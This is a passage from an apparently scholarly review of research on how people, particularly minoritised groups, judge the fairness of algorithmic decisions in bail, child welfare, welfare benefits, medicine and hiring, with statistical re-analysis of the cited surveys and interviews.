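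Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point to earlier research in which US conservatives tended to explain crime by individual choices and liberals by social conditions. Someone who thinks a teenager chose to offend has more reason to count the offence against them later. Politics also matters outside the United States. NatCen, a British social research organisation, reported in 2025 that both political values and demographics shape people's views of AI.

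### Why the result for race is weak evidence

Being white was not significantly associated with the average rating or with the rating of any single predictor. The average gap was −0.09 points (standard error 0.116; 95 per cent confidence interval about −0.32 to 0.13), which rules out a large average gap between white respondents and all other respondents combined. According to a preprint of the same paper, the sample had a 97 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized gap (half a standard deviation) between these two groups.

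But the people grouped as "everyone else" do not share one experience of the courts. Only about 22 per cent of them were Black, and there were more Asian than Black respondents. If Black respondents had rated a predictor a full point lower than other respondents did, the average for the combined non-white group would have fallen by only 0.22 points. The standard errors for single predictors range from 0.12 to 0.23, so the researchers would probably have missed the difference. Analysing Black respondents separately would have helped little, since the researchers had planned the sample to detect only large differences for groups that small.

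The result for juvenile felonies is also uncertain. White respondents rated this predictor's fairness 0.41 points lower than others did, with a confidence interval from −0.84 to 0.02. In the preprint, the same coefficient had a slightly smaller standard error and was significant, so its significance depended on details of the statistical model. The direction is surprising because young people of colour in the United States are more likely than white youths to have a juvenile arrest, yet respondents of colour rated the predictor as fairer. The preprint's explanation is that white respondents knew about racial bias in juvenile arrests and wanted to give a respectable answer. Albach and Wright had also found people of colour rating a few predictors as fairer, though only 21 of the 4,536 associations they tested with race, gender or education were significant.

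Because the regression compares respondents with the same politics, it could hide an effect of race. If discrimination makes some people more liberal, and being liberal makes them stricter about predictors, that whole effect would appear as an effect of politics. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues left political leaning out to check for this, age became significant, but they report no such change for race. Controlling for politics therefore probably did not hide a large racial gap in this sample, though it could have hidden one among the 19 Black respondents. The regression also controls for attendance at a bail hearing, which removes any difference that arises because some groups attend more hearings.

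### Attending a bail hearing

People who had attended a bail hearing rated juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than people who had not, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. The difference for felonies is as large as that between respondents more than two steps apart on the political scale. Attendees' average rating across all eight predictors was 0.26 points lower, which was not significant. None of the other four experiences had a significant association with any rating, although too few people had heard of COMPAS or worked in law for the survey to detect medium-sized differences reliably.

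The researchers described this part of the study as exploratory, and it needs to be replicated. They estimated 80 coefficients, one for each combination of ten characteristics and eight predictors. Excluding politics leaves 72, of which three passed the 5 per cent threshold. Chance alone would produce three or four. The coefficient for juvenile felonies also passed a stricter threshold (p < 0.01), so it is less likely to be a fluke. The coefficient for juvenile misdemeanours adds little evidence, because people's opinions of the two juvenile predictors are probably correlated.

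If the difference is real, it may be because people learned something at the hearing, for instance that juvenile court records are confidential in many places. That would also explain why they did not rate race lower than others did, since most people already know that the law protects it. Or the hearing may have been painful and made them more sympathetic to defendants. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also mention self-interest, but they cannot test it because, to make the survey less intrusive, they did not ask whether people had attended as a defendant, victim, lawyer or something else.

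The researchers also did not ask whether people had suffered discrimination, which is different from attending a hearing. People were not randomly assigned to attend hearings, so something else about those who attend, such as where they live, could explain their ratings.

### When the question states who would lose

In the 2022 survey, respondents rated gender and race without reading how the model would use them. Group differences have been clearer when researchers explained the consequences.

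Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, asked respondents whether a program that recommends courses to students should use gender. Using gender would make the recommendations more accurate but make the program less likely to recommend science classes to women. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers favouring the use of gender.

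| Sample | Men | Women | Mean, men | Mean, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and email lists | 91 | 72 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Google Consumer Surveys | 291 | 282 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Computer science students, before a lecture | 65 | 22 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The gap was significant in all three samples. In the largest, 41 per cent of men and 29 per cent of women chose 4 or higher. Pierson then gave the students an hour-long lecture on algorithmic fairness, with discussion. Both sexes became somewhat more willing to use gender, but the gap remained, with means of 2.5 for men and 1.6 for women.

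Another of Pierson's questions suggests that women's concern about fairness extends beyond their own group. She asked whether a program that predicts reoffending should avoid racial disparities even if this made it less accurate. Women favoured this more than men did, by 5.0 to 3.9 in the social media sample and 5.3 to 4.4 among the students before the lecture. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports that 75.0 per cent of women and 46.5 per cent of men were concerned about the underrepresentation of minorities in AI, but it had only 100 respondents, of whom about 28 were women, judging by the percentages. Pierson had too few respondents from racial minorities to compare racial groups.

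A later study had enough participants to compare white people with everyone else. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one about hiring and the other about bail, with 1,193 US participants, of whom 799 were white, 172 Black and 107 Asian. Participants read about an algorithm that treated everyone equally, one that favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination (an "affirmative" algorithm), one that favoured historically privileged groups, or one with no stated treatment of groups. The descriptions did not name any group.

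In the bail experiment, participants of colour rated the affirmative algorithm as fairer than white participants did, and they trusted and supported it more. They rated it about as favourably as the algorithm that treated everyone equally, while white participants rated it about as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. This racial difference was modest, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings. There was no such difference for the other bail algorithms or for any hiring algorithm.

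An affirmative algorithm in effect uses group membership as a predictor that counts in the group's favour. The result therefore suggests that people's views of race as a predictor depend on whether the model counts it for or against a group, which the 2022 respondents had to guess. The result only partly fits group-justifying behaviour. If participants of colour were simply siding with their own group, they should also have judged the algorithm that favoured the privileged more harshly than white participants did, but they did not.

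Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree about affirmative algorithms because they disagree about who is marginalised. In the bail experiment, where ratings differed by race, white participants were less likely to name racial minorities when asked which groups came to mind. The hiring experiment found no racial difference in either the ratings or the naming of racial minorities. These group-level patterns fit the explanation, but they do not show that the individuals who named racial minorities were the ones who approved of the algorithm. The researchers suspect that personal experience of discrimination in criminal justice explains the racial difference in the bail experiment, but they did not measure such experience.

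### Larger samples of minoritised people

Some recent surveys include many more minoritised people, but they asked about AI in general or about whole systems instead of predictors. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), researchers in the United Kingdom recruited extra Black and Asian people, people on lower incomes and people with few digital skills, because surveys usually include too few of them. The 3,513 respondents included 198 Black and 433 Asian people. The institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* reports that 57 per cent of Black people and 52 per cent of Asian people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39 per cent of the general population. The 18-point gap between Black people and the general population is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is about 7 points either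 way for a group of 198.

A US survey suggests the opposite about race. Haimson (2025), in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, describes how he and his colleagues surveyed over 700 people, oversampling trans, nonbinary and disabled people and racial minorities. Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes to AI, and disabled people were more negative than nondisabled people. But people of colour, especially Black participants, were more positive than white participants.

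The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, because a Black respondent can be hopeful about AI in general and worried about the police using it to recognise faces. But the difference between them shows that a person's general attitude to AI is a poor guide to their view of a particular use, and probably a poorer guide to their view of a particular predictor.

In the University of Michigan School of Information press release *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence*, Haimson attributes people's wariness to their experience of systems that misidentify, exclude or harm them because of their gender or disability. This interpretation is plausible for trans people whom facial recognition has misclassified, but the results for Black participants make it harder to accept as a general rule, because researchers have also extensively documented racial bias in AI. Haimson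 thinks these participants may be pragmatic or hopeful about the technology despite the harm.

Research on welfare benefits provides better evidence that experience matters. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first two of their three studies, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Claimants' answers averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants' in the United States and 5.7 points lower in the United Kingdom, where the researchers asked about one benefit, Universal Credit.

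The researchers also asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to accept the AI, by 6.4 points in the United States and by 4.2 points in the United Kingdom, even though the British participants could earn money for accurate guesses. British non-claimants who had received other benefits in the past, or who knew a claimant, did not guess detectably better. Claimants may therefore differ from others because they have a claim at stake now, or because they are poorer, rather than because they know more about the system.

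### How experience could change a verdict

The 2018 surveys suggested that people mostly agree on how much weight to give each latent property. If so, experience could still affect a person's verdict by changing which properties they think a predictor has.

Two hypothetical raters, Dana and Ruth, are judging whether juvenile felonies are a fair predictor for bail. Both give each of the eight properties the weight estimated in 2018, and they agree about seven of them. Dana has never seen a juvenile record used in court and rates the reliability of such records at 6 out of 7. Ruth rates it at 3. She went to her brother's bail hearing, where the prosecutor cited a juvenile felony charge that a judge had dismissed years before.

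Suppose that Dana's ratings give odds of 1.5 to 1 that she will call the predictor fair, which is a 60 per cent chance. Each point of reliability multiplies the odds by 1.27, and Ruth's rating is three points lower, so her odds are

1.5 ÷ 1.27³ ≈ 0.73

or a 42 per cent chance. The regression would predict "fair" for Dana and "unfair" for Ruth. If the hearing also led Ruth to rate the record's relevance one point lower, her odds would fall by a further factor of 2.47, leaving a 23 per cent chance.

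Ruth could reach the same verdict in other ways. She might agree with Dana about all eight properties but have come to care more about privacy, or she might take the side of defendants because her brother was one. A survey that records only her attendance and her verdict would not show which explanation is right. If Ruth and Dana disagree only about reliability, an audit of juvenile records might settle the matter, and Ruth's experience would be a good reason to carry one out. But an audit would not settle a disagreement about how much privacy should count.

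No published study appears to have tested whether experience affects judgements of fairness through the latent properties. The researchers measured the properties in 2018 and experience of bail hearings in 2022, but neither study measured both. A future survey could do so and check whether the 0.82-point gap shrinks once the regression includes each person's ratings of reliability and relevance. It would need many more than 48 people who had attended a hearing, and it should ask what their role was and whether they had faced discrimination.

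Even that survey would only show a correlation, so an experiment would be better. The closest so far is part of the study by Lima and colleagues, in which some participants read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination in hiring or bail before they judged an algorithm. This made no significant difference to their ratings. However, the paragraphs were impersonal, and the researchers suggest trying accounts of one person's experience, which earlier studies found better than facts at bridging political divides. An account like Ruth's, about a particular record that was wrong, would test the path more directly if participants also rated the record's reliability.

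## What minoritised people say about automated decisions

A survey can show that someone thinks a predictor is unfair without showing why. In interviews and workshops, people can explain their reasons, including ones that researchers did not think to list. Some have had experiences like the fictional Ruth's, who came to doubt juvenile records at her brother's bail hearing.

Interviews can establish that a reason exists and how it works, such as which experience led a person to doubt which predictor, but not how common the reason is. Researchers often find participants through community groups and personal contacts, talk to those willing to give up an hour or a day, and choose whom to quote. If ten people in a workshop make the same point, some may have got it from the others.

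The objections in these studies fall roughly into five kinds, though a single complaint often mixes several. Only three resemble any of the eight latent properties from the 2018 bail surveys. The other two concern the model or the institution as a whole, while the eight properties describe single predictors.

| Objection | What participants had in mind | Closest latent property |
|---|---|---|
| The decision repeats a pattern known from human institutions | Advertisements for low-income loans | Causes disparity in outcomes |
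| The record came about in an unfair way | Number of past child welfare cases | Reliability, privacy |
| Fixed categories misread the person | Zip code, ethnicity | Relevance |
| The person has to do the work of correcting errors | A suspended housing account | None |
| The system should not exist | Risk scores for families | None |

### Recognising a familiar pattern

*A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Woodruff, Fox and colleagues, 2018) reports on five workshops with 44 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area in summer 2016. Two were for people with low incomes and no college degree, one was for Black women, one for Black and mixed-race men and women, and one for Hispanic men and women. The participants knew that Google was running the study on its own premises, which may have affected what they said about the company.

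Each workshop lasted five hours. The researchers explained what they called "algorithmic discrimination" and presented three cases. In one, a news site showed a man advertisements for high-paying jobs and a woman advertisements for low-wage work. In another, a search engine's suggestions seemed to stereotype Black men and children as criminals. In the third, a restaurant app left out businesses in high-crime neighbourhoods. Participants imagined they were in charge at the company and proposed a response. The researchers later interviewed 11 of the most engaged participants.

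Most participants had not heard of algorithmic unfairness before, but most had extensive experience of discrimination and reasoned from that experience. They talked about police stopping them for "driving while Black" and shop staff following them around. One participant, who was constantly offered low-income credit cards and loans online, said of the advertisers, "they've already labeled me as the low income person". Participants also described getting offers of predatory loans by post, so the practice was already familiar to them when they saw it online.

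People may also apply a pattern they have seen in one institution to another. *Valuing lived experience and co-design solutions to counter racial inequality in data* (Quyoum and Wong, 2024) draws on 100 interviews with people from minoritised ethnic groups in England and Scotland, recruited with the help of five community organisations. Between May 2022 and March 2023, interviewers from minoritised ethnic groups asked them about digital health, housing and energy services. Only 49 of the 100 used such a service, alone or with help. The article describes six people in detail, all aged between 38 and 53.

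One of the six, a 40-year-old Scottish Pakistani man in Glasgow, said police had stopped him 48 times. He is now reluctant to give any service his name, his location or even data on his energy use, and he blocks online tracking. "Much like with the police, I will not disclose anything online," he said. This is group-based mistrust, meaning distrust of an institution because of how it has treated one's group, and it has spread from the police to companies.

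This reasoning can go wrong, since an energy company's model may treat its customers equally whatever the police do. But a customer who cannot inspect the model has little other evidence. Institutions also work together. A Black British woman in Manchester told the interviewer that the National Health Service (NHS) and Google were "all joined", and Quyoum and Wong point out that the NHS has had partnerships with Google's DeepMind and the data company Palantir.

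People who had experienced discrimination did not notice every kind of unfairness. Woodruff and colleagues found that participants cared deeply about visible stereotypes, such as the search suggestions, but mostly dismissed small statistical differences between groups as natural imperfection. One said, "I don't expect perfection, of course." Yet small differences can add up when a model makes millions of decisions. Participants also rarely or never mentioned two causes that specialists often discuss: unrepresentative training data and models that are less accurate for some groups. Few people could learn about either from their own treatment, because seeing them requires comparing many cases.

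Woodruff and colleagues cite a survey by Plane and colleagues as evidence of how common such concern is. Almost half of the respondents said that using race to choose the audience for a job advertisement was a moderate or severe problem, and Black respondents rated it as more severe than others did.

### Objecting to how a record came about

Child protection agencies in the United States investigate reports of abuse and neglect, and can place children in foster care. Some agencies use predictive models to help staff decide which families to investigate. Most of these models use a family's demographic details, other than race, and its past dealings with the agency.

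For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers, parents affected by the child welfare system, or people who were both. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. The researchers used diagrams to explain how predictive models work, then asked about the models' pros and cons and about an ideal system for protecting children. They also invited everyone to write down ideas for changing the models or child welfare itself.

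One participant, who had grown up in foster care and now ran a private child welfare agency, argued that a family's number of past cases reflects on the agency that handled them rather than on the family: "It's measuring the system." If a family has had six open cases, she said, the agency has failed to help it six times.

Her argument is stronger than it may seem. Suppose two families treat their children in exactly the same way. One lives where teachers and police seldom call the agency, and has a 10 per cent chance of being reported each year. The other lives where they call it often, and has a 30 per cent chance. Over six years, the first family can expect 0.6 reports and the second 1.8. A model that adds points for each report will rate the second family as riskier. If the model's task is to predict further reports, a test of its accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the second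 family is in fact three times as likely to be reported in any given year.

Agencies rarely observe abuse directly, so the models predict a recorded event, like the arrests in the COMPAS data. Several participants wanted the models to include data on the agency's side of the case, such as who the caseworker was and what help the family received.

For *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, Washington (2025) interviewed 13 Black parents and read more than 1,300 pages of public records to study how New York City collects the data for its models. The city's models use over 260 data points. In one model, at least 70 data points come from an assessment by caseworkers, and at least 21 concern enrolments in therapy programmes. The models' scores influence how closely staff monitor a family and whether they think it is ready to leave the agency's services.

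One parent, whom Washington calls Kassy, was a 25-year-old student with a three-month-old son. In 2023 she went to a police station to report that the boy's father had assaulted her. An officer reported the matter to the state's child abuse hotline, and caseworkers came to her home that night and told her to undress the baby. On a later visit they quickly read her a medical release form and asked her to sign it. She signed because, she said, "I just wanted them out of my face and out of my life". Another mother said that when she refused to sign, staff lied to the judge and stopped her visits to her children in foster care.

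Parents do not see their scores, so it is unclear whether any of this raised Kassy's. Washington also mentions early research suggesting that algorithms have not increased racial disparities in child welfare. That research addresses the charge that the models make the system more discriminatory, but not Kassy's complaint, which is about pressure. Her complaint holds even if the information is true, as does the legal objection to evidence from an illegal search.

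In both studies, asking for help created the record. A mother in one of Stapleton and colleagues' workshops had called a domestic violence hotline, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. Another parent said that communities hide their struggles because they fear this. If so, using requests for help as a predictor could do harm even when the model is accurate, because it discourages families from asking.

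### Being misread by fixed categories

Participants in the workshops run by Woodruff and colleagues thought it very unfair to choose what a person sees based on how similar people behave. "It's not accurate if you're just basing it on a group," one said. Another objected that "not every woman's the same". The US adults whom Kiviat surveyed about insurance and lending made much the same complaint about being grouped with people in different circumstances.

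In child welfare, people complained mostly about zip codes and demographic details, which ten participants in the study by Stapleton and colleagues wanted to keep out of the models. A mother who trained other parents as advocates said it was unfair to infer from her neighbours' cases that she would probably have one too. There are two objections to using zip codes. The first is that a zip code reveals nothing about how a particular person treats her children. The second is that it is a proxy for race and class, so using it makes it easier to justify treating poor and Black families differently. Better data on individuals could weaken the first objection, but the second would remain for as long as the model used zip codes.

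Some parents also complained about what the categories leave out. One worried that the models don't account for what parents do to keep their children safe. About ten participants wanted the models, and the agencies, to give more weight to families' strengths.

Quyoum and Wong found that people adjust how they describe their ethnicity on forms. A British Pakistani man in Glasgow writes "British/Pakistani" on application forms because he believes "Pakistani" alone lowers his chances, especially for housing. A Black woman in Manchester chooses a broad label such as "Black other" and calls her answer "purposefully vague". She said forms rarely give a reason for the question. Other people preferred "Asian" to "Asian-Bangladeshi", or left the question blank.

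Quyoum and Wong point out that vague answers about ethnicity may protect the individual but make discrimination harder to detect. Suppose that 100 Bangladeshi people apply for housing and the service rejects 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 had expected unfair treatment and ticked "Asian other", the records will show 80 Bangladeshi applicants and 20 rejections, a rejection rate of 25 per cent instead of 40.

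The interviewees disagreed about whether to answer questions about their ethnicity. Some thought the data helped services check that they were treating people equally, and some worried that refusing would look suspicious. One woman understood why services asked, because a relative worked in the NHS, but still felt uncomfortable. Their willingness may depend on what the data are for. Quyoum and Wong cite a 2022 survey by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, in which Black respondents were more comfortable than any other ethnic group with sharing personal data to check whether services are fair.

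### Doing the work of correcting errors

A British Bangladeshi mother in east London, another of the six people Quyoum and Wong describe, became homeless and moved into temporary housing in a half-demolished tower block. The service had suspended the online account she needed to bid for a permanent home, and two years later it had still not fixed the problem. When a slab of concrete fell just in front of her and her daughter, she phoned to report it, and staff told her to send an email. She sent many, using mobile data because she was reluctant to pay for an internet contract without knowing how long she would stay. She was also handling online health services for several other people.

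Her account does not show that an algorithm suspended her or decided her place in the queue, and a member of staff may have made the mistake. But she could not tell, and with nobody to speak to in person, she began to wonder whether the service was ignoring her because of her background. An unexplained error can therefore look like discrimination, and may sometimes be.

Parents expected child welfare models to add to the same kind of work. One mother in the workshops run by Stapleton and colleagues said that besides fighting the agency, "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". Persuading a caseworker that a score is wrong might not be enough, because workers said they feared blame if they went against a score and a child later died. Two participants wanted researchers to give parents' advocates data to disprove false claims by agencies.

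A person also has to know there is something to correct. Only two of Washington's 13 parents had heard of the city's algorithms. Kassy asked a support programme for copies of the papers she had signed but never received them.

None of the eight latent properties covers this burden. Two predictors could be wrong equally often, and so equally reliable, but one's errors might take a phone call to correct and the other's two years of emails. Those who depend most on public services face the most such errors, and often have the least time and money to deal with them. At a workshop that Quyoum and Wong held in Glasgow in October 2023, one participant asked for somewhere to go when a form or service is not working, and someone there who can fix it.

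### Doubting that the system should exist

Some people object to the institution that uses the model, and changing the model's predictors would not satisfy them. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops with 83 people, including families in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. They found that general distrust of the existing system contributed a great deal to people's discomfort with algorithms, and recommended more transparency and better communication.

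In *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020), participants approved of offering young mothers supportive services such as home visits. But they took it as a threat if the person making the offer told a mother that women like her had a one in five chance of losing their child to foster care, and a four in five chance sounded like a bigger threat. They were entirely opposed to any mention of a statistical tool.

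This reaction complicates the recommendation of transparency. An agency could make the offer more welcome by not mentioning the model, but that would hide the model from the people it scores. Most of the New York parents did not know about the models, and Kassy felt dehumanised when she found out during her interview. If people object both to being told about the score and to not being told, they may be afraid of what the agency can do to them, and the wording is probably not the main problem.

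Stapleton and colleagues asked whether agencies should use these models at all, a more basic question than Brown and colleagues asked. Of the 32 participants who answered a survey question about outcomes, 19 disagreed that current models would improve them, 8 were neutral and 5 agreed. Twenty-six said they did not trust child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one said they did. Participants proposed alternatives that involved little or no technology, such as smaller caseloads, changes to the law and giving the money directly to families. Kassy made a point similar to Washington's, that if families had received the resources they needed, "they wouldn't need that technology".

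These figures do not show that 59 per cent of affected parents and workers reject the models. The researchers recruited 13 participants through an organisation for parents affected by the system, and most of the others through contacts who passed on the invitation, so people with strong criticisms were probably more likely to come. The researchers also argue in the paper that agencies should not use the models. However, they surveyed people before and after the workshops and found no significant change in opinion, so the discussion itself does not seem to have turned people against the models.

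Each study's design also affected what participants could say. Brown and colleagues worked with a child welfare agency and asked about scenarios tied to particular design choices, so participants who wanted no model had fewer chances to say so. Stapleton and colleagues worked independently and asked open questions. Their participants wanted strict rules on what agencies may do with the data and more say for families in whether and how agencies use the models, but did not ask for more transparency.

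### Support for automation and other disagreements

Not everyone in the workshops run by Stapleton and colleagues opposed the models. One participant, who licensed care providers for a government agency and had been through an investigation, expected reform of the system to take a long time and thought that "in the meantime" a model with the right data might remove some of the caseworkers' personal bias. A few others agreed that the models could bring small improvements alongside larger changes.

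Parents and workers agreed more than the researchers had expected, though workers who are critical of their employer may have been more likely to take part. Most disagreements had parents and workers on both sides. In one workshop, all four participants worked in child welfare and wanted to abolish the child welfare system and start again, but two of them wanted to keep the predictive tools. A participant in another workshop wanted to reform the system but scrap the tools. Someone who surveyed only trust in the agency would have wrongly predicted what these three people thought of the tools.

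Participants in the study by Woodruff and colleagues disagreed about who was to blame for unfair results. Many held programmers responsible, because they assumed most programmers were privileged white men who did not know other people's lives. Some thought the search suggestions merely reflected what the public typed, and one said, "The problem is us." Most participants still expected the company to act, but a few objected that this would restrict free speech or not be feasible.

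Support was stronger among health leaders in New Zealand. *Fair machine learning models for disease prediction* reports interviews from the second half of 2022 with health experts, including leading figures in Māori, Pasifika (Pacific Islander) and Asian communities. The interviews covered which data family doctors should hold for predicting disease, how to reduce bias in the models and how to include a community's views. The leaders found such models highly acceptable. They agreed that the models must not create or worsen inequities, and worried most about the effects on vulnerable people, such as middle-aged and older Māori and those in deprived areas. They disagreed about how much unnecessary worry a model's benefits can justify when it warns people who would never have become ill.

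These leaders may be more favourable than the patients they speak for, since they work in health and know how early treatment can help. But the predictions also have different consequences, since predicting a high risk of disease can lead to an earlier appointment, while predicting a high risk of neglect can lead to an investigation.

The same distinction appears within child welfare. In *Calculated Risks*, a conference paper on the New York research, Washington (2026) reports that several parents said being flagged by the agency had moved them up the list for public housing. By then, one of the city's models was designed to prioritise families for housing. Some participants in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops also wanted models to send families help instead of investigators. Others feared that this would bring more families under surveillance, because staff most often report the families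 who have the most contact with services.

Some participants accepted even the use of zip codes if it was for the right purpose. The agency head who said that past cases measure the system worried, like others, that using zip codes to score families would justify discrimination. But she also suggested using data to find the three zip codes with the most child protection cases, then asking large local companies to create jobs there that pay a living wage.

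## Comparing the algorithm with human decision-makers

The licensing worker who thought a model might remove some of the caseworkers' personal bias was comparing it with the people who make the decisions now. Someone who makes that comparison may accept a model with obvious faults if they think badly enough of the people it would replace.

Suppose a person gives a human decision-maker a fairness rating of H and an algorithm a rating of A. The algorithm's relative standing is

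A − H

Bad experience of human decision-makers lowers a person's rating of them (H), so the algorithm compares better even if the person's opinion of it hasn't improved. But distrust can also spread to the algorithm and lower its rating (A). The man in Glasgow whom police had stopped 48 times, for example, now withholds data from energy companies too. Bad experience therefore makes people more open to automation only if H falls further than A.

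In most samples, the algorithm initially scores lower than the human decision-maker (A − H is negative). *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?* (Lee and Rich, 2021) reviews experiments in which people trusted algorithms less than humans, especially for tasks that seemed subjective or seemed to need attention to the individual. Most participants came from Mechanical Turk, whose workers are mainly white. In the one study that reported race, 79 per cent of participants were white and 3.8 per cent were Black. Lee and Rich suspected that the finding reflected the views of people who trust human institutions.

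### Medical mistrust and skin-cancer screening

They tested this in medicine, where Black Americans have long reported worse treatment and less trust in doctors than white Americans. They measured group-based mistrust with a 12-item scale about how health workers treat people of the respondent's own ethnic group. For example, disagreeing with "Doctors have the best interests of people of my ethnic group in mind" raises the score.

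Lee and Rich recruited Black and white US adults through a service that lets researchers select Mechanical Turk workers by race. They measured mistrust, then invited the same people to a second survey a week later. The delay makes it less likely that questions about unequal treatment influenced the later answers. After exclusions, 187 people remained, 45 per cent of them Black. Mistrust averaged 3.93 out of 7 among Black participants and 2.55 among white participants.

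In the second survey, all participants imagined sending photographs of their skin to a website that screens for cancer. Some read that a dermatologist would examine the photographs, and the others read that an "AI dermatologist" would. The two descriptions were otherwise nearly identical, and both said that the examiner had learned from a large set of images. Participants then rated the fairness of the outcome, the fairness of their treatment, and their trust in the decision, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

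The researchers divided participants at the median mistrust score. About 80 per cent of the low-mistrust group was white, and 73 per cent of the high-mistrust group was Black.

| | AI | Physician | AI minus physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, low mistrust | 5.18 | 5.99 | −0.81 |
| Fairness, high mistrust | 4.81 | 5.17 | −0.36 |
| Trust, low mistrust | 4.98 | 5.78 | −0.80 |
| Trust, high mistrust | 4.66 | 5.01 | −0.35 |

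Both gaps were significant in the low-mistrust group, and neither was in the high-mistrust group. These results do not establish Lee and Rich's conclusion that people with high mistrust see the two decision-makers as equally fair. Judging by the published standard errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the high-mistrust group's fairness gap runs from about −0.87 to 0.15. The data are therefore compatible with no gap, but also with one as large as the low-mistrust group's (−0.81).

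Showing that mistrust changes the comparison requires testing whether the two groups' fairness gaps differ from each other (a test of interaction). Lee and Rich report separate tests for each group but no interaction test for mistrust. The gaps differ by 0.45 points with a standard error of about 0.33, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.17. The difference may well be real, but a study would need nearly 800 participants to have a good chance of detecting one of that size. Splitting people at the median also discards information, because it treats someone just above the median the same as the most mistrustful person in the sample.

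The direction of the ratings is still informative. The physician's fairness rating was 0.82 points lower in the high-mistrust group than in the low-mistrust group, and the AI's was 0.37 points lower. Mistrustful people did not warm to the AI. They rated both decision-makers lower, and the physician lost more. (They still placed both above the midpoint of 4, so "equally unfair" would overstate their view.)

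Race alone did not explain the pattern. The gap in fairness ratings between the AI and the physician did not differ significantly between Black and white participants, and the two groups gave similar ratings when mistrust was low. In the high-mistrust group, Black participants gave lower fairness ratings than white participants (4.82 versus 5.40), but they were also more mistrustful.

People can mistrust medicine without having had bad experiences with their own doctors, as the 21 follow-up interviews show. Lee and Rich interviewed 15 Black and six white people, deliberately choosing mostly people with medium or high mistrust. Seven of the 17 people in that group described bad experiences, such as doctors who talked down to them or did not listen. One woman said emergency doctors assumed she had diabetes because of her weight. But a Black woman with high mistrust said doctors had mostly treated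 her fairly, and put this down to living in a mainly Black community where most of her doctors were Black or from other minorities. She might well prefer her own doctor to an AI but still choose the AI over a doctor she had never met.

Developers often propose keeping a doctor involved to make patients trust medical AI. Lee and Rich question whether this would reassure people who mistrust doctors. That probably depends on the doctor. Two interviewees did want to know whether a doctor would take part or check the AI's results.

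### Discrimination at work

*&lt;/Click to begin your digital interview&gt;* (Koch-Bayram, Kaibel and colleagues, 2023) provides the missing test of whether experience of discrimination changes how people judge an algorithm compared with a person. Participants recorded themselves answering three job interview questions, such as how they had handled several deadlines at once. They believed they were trying out a real company's selection process. The researchers told some that an algorithm would evaluate the application and others that a person would. Participants then rated the fairness of the process from 1 to 5 and reported any discrimination they had suffered at work, including over ethnicity, gender or age.

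The first study had 209 US participants, 57 per cent of them white and 12 per cent Black. The average fairness rating was 3.25 for the algorithm and 3.56 for the person. Discrimination scores ran from 1 to 5 with a mean of 2.46, and the regression implies that

A − H = −0.32 + 0.31 × (discrimination score − 2.46)

Someone with a score of about 1.4, one standard deviation below the mean, would rate the algorithm 0.65 points lower than the human decision-maker. At a score of about 3.5, the gap is zero. The interaction was significant (p = 0.023).

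In a second study, 302 people in the United Kingdom reported which of five unfair events, such as not getting a job, they had experienced. The sample was 67 per cent white and 14 per cent Black. The interaction was again significant (p = 0.012), but smaller. Participants with little experience of discrimination rated the algorithm 0.78 points lower than a manager, and those with much experience rated it 0.24 points lower. According to this regression, a person would need to have experienced more than four of the five events to rate the algorithm as highly as a manager.

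In the US study, each extra point of discrimination lowered the fairness rating of the human evaluator by 0.22 and raised that of the algorithm by 0.09. In the British study, each unfair event lowered the human's rating by 0.14 and raised the algorithm's by 0.05. In both studies, nearly three-quarters of the change in the gap between the two ratings comes from the drop in the human's rating, as the comparison account predicts. These figures show no sign of distrust spreading to the algorithm.

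Ethnicity did not change the gap in either study. Both studies pooled everyone who was not white, as the 2022 bail survey did, and their samples included only about 25 and 41 Black people, so this is weak evidence about any one group. But the result agrees with Lee and Rich's finding that race made no significant difference to the comparison. People's experiences seem to matter more than the group they belong to.

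The source of past discrimination may also matter. In *Justice Evaluations of Algorithmic Management*, Moritz and Wehner (2026) studied software that takes over tasks from managers. Participants judged it less just than human management, but the gap was smaller when another person had discriminated against them in the past. Moritz and Schmidt's *Trust in Algorithmic Management* reports the same result for discrimination by a supervisor, from an earlier experiment with 173 people that it describes as research in progress. In Moritz and Wehner's second experiment, past discrimination by an algorithm made no detectable difference. In principle, it should lower ratings of the algorithm and widen the gap, but with 83 participants the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect.

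People who have had bad dealings with an institution do not always prefer an algorithm to its staff. The welfare claimants whom Dong and colleagues surveyed were less willing than other people to let an AI decide on claims. But they knew that this AI wrongly rejected more claims than public servants did. The job applicants had no such information about their evaluator and had to rely on experience.

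### The order of comparison

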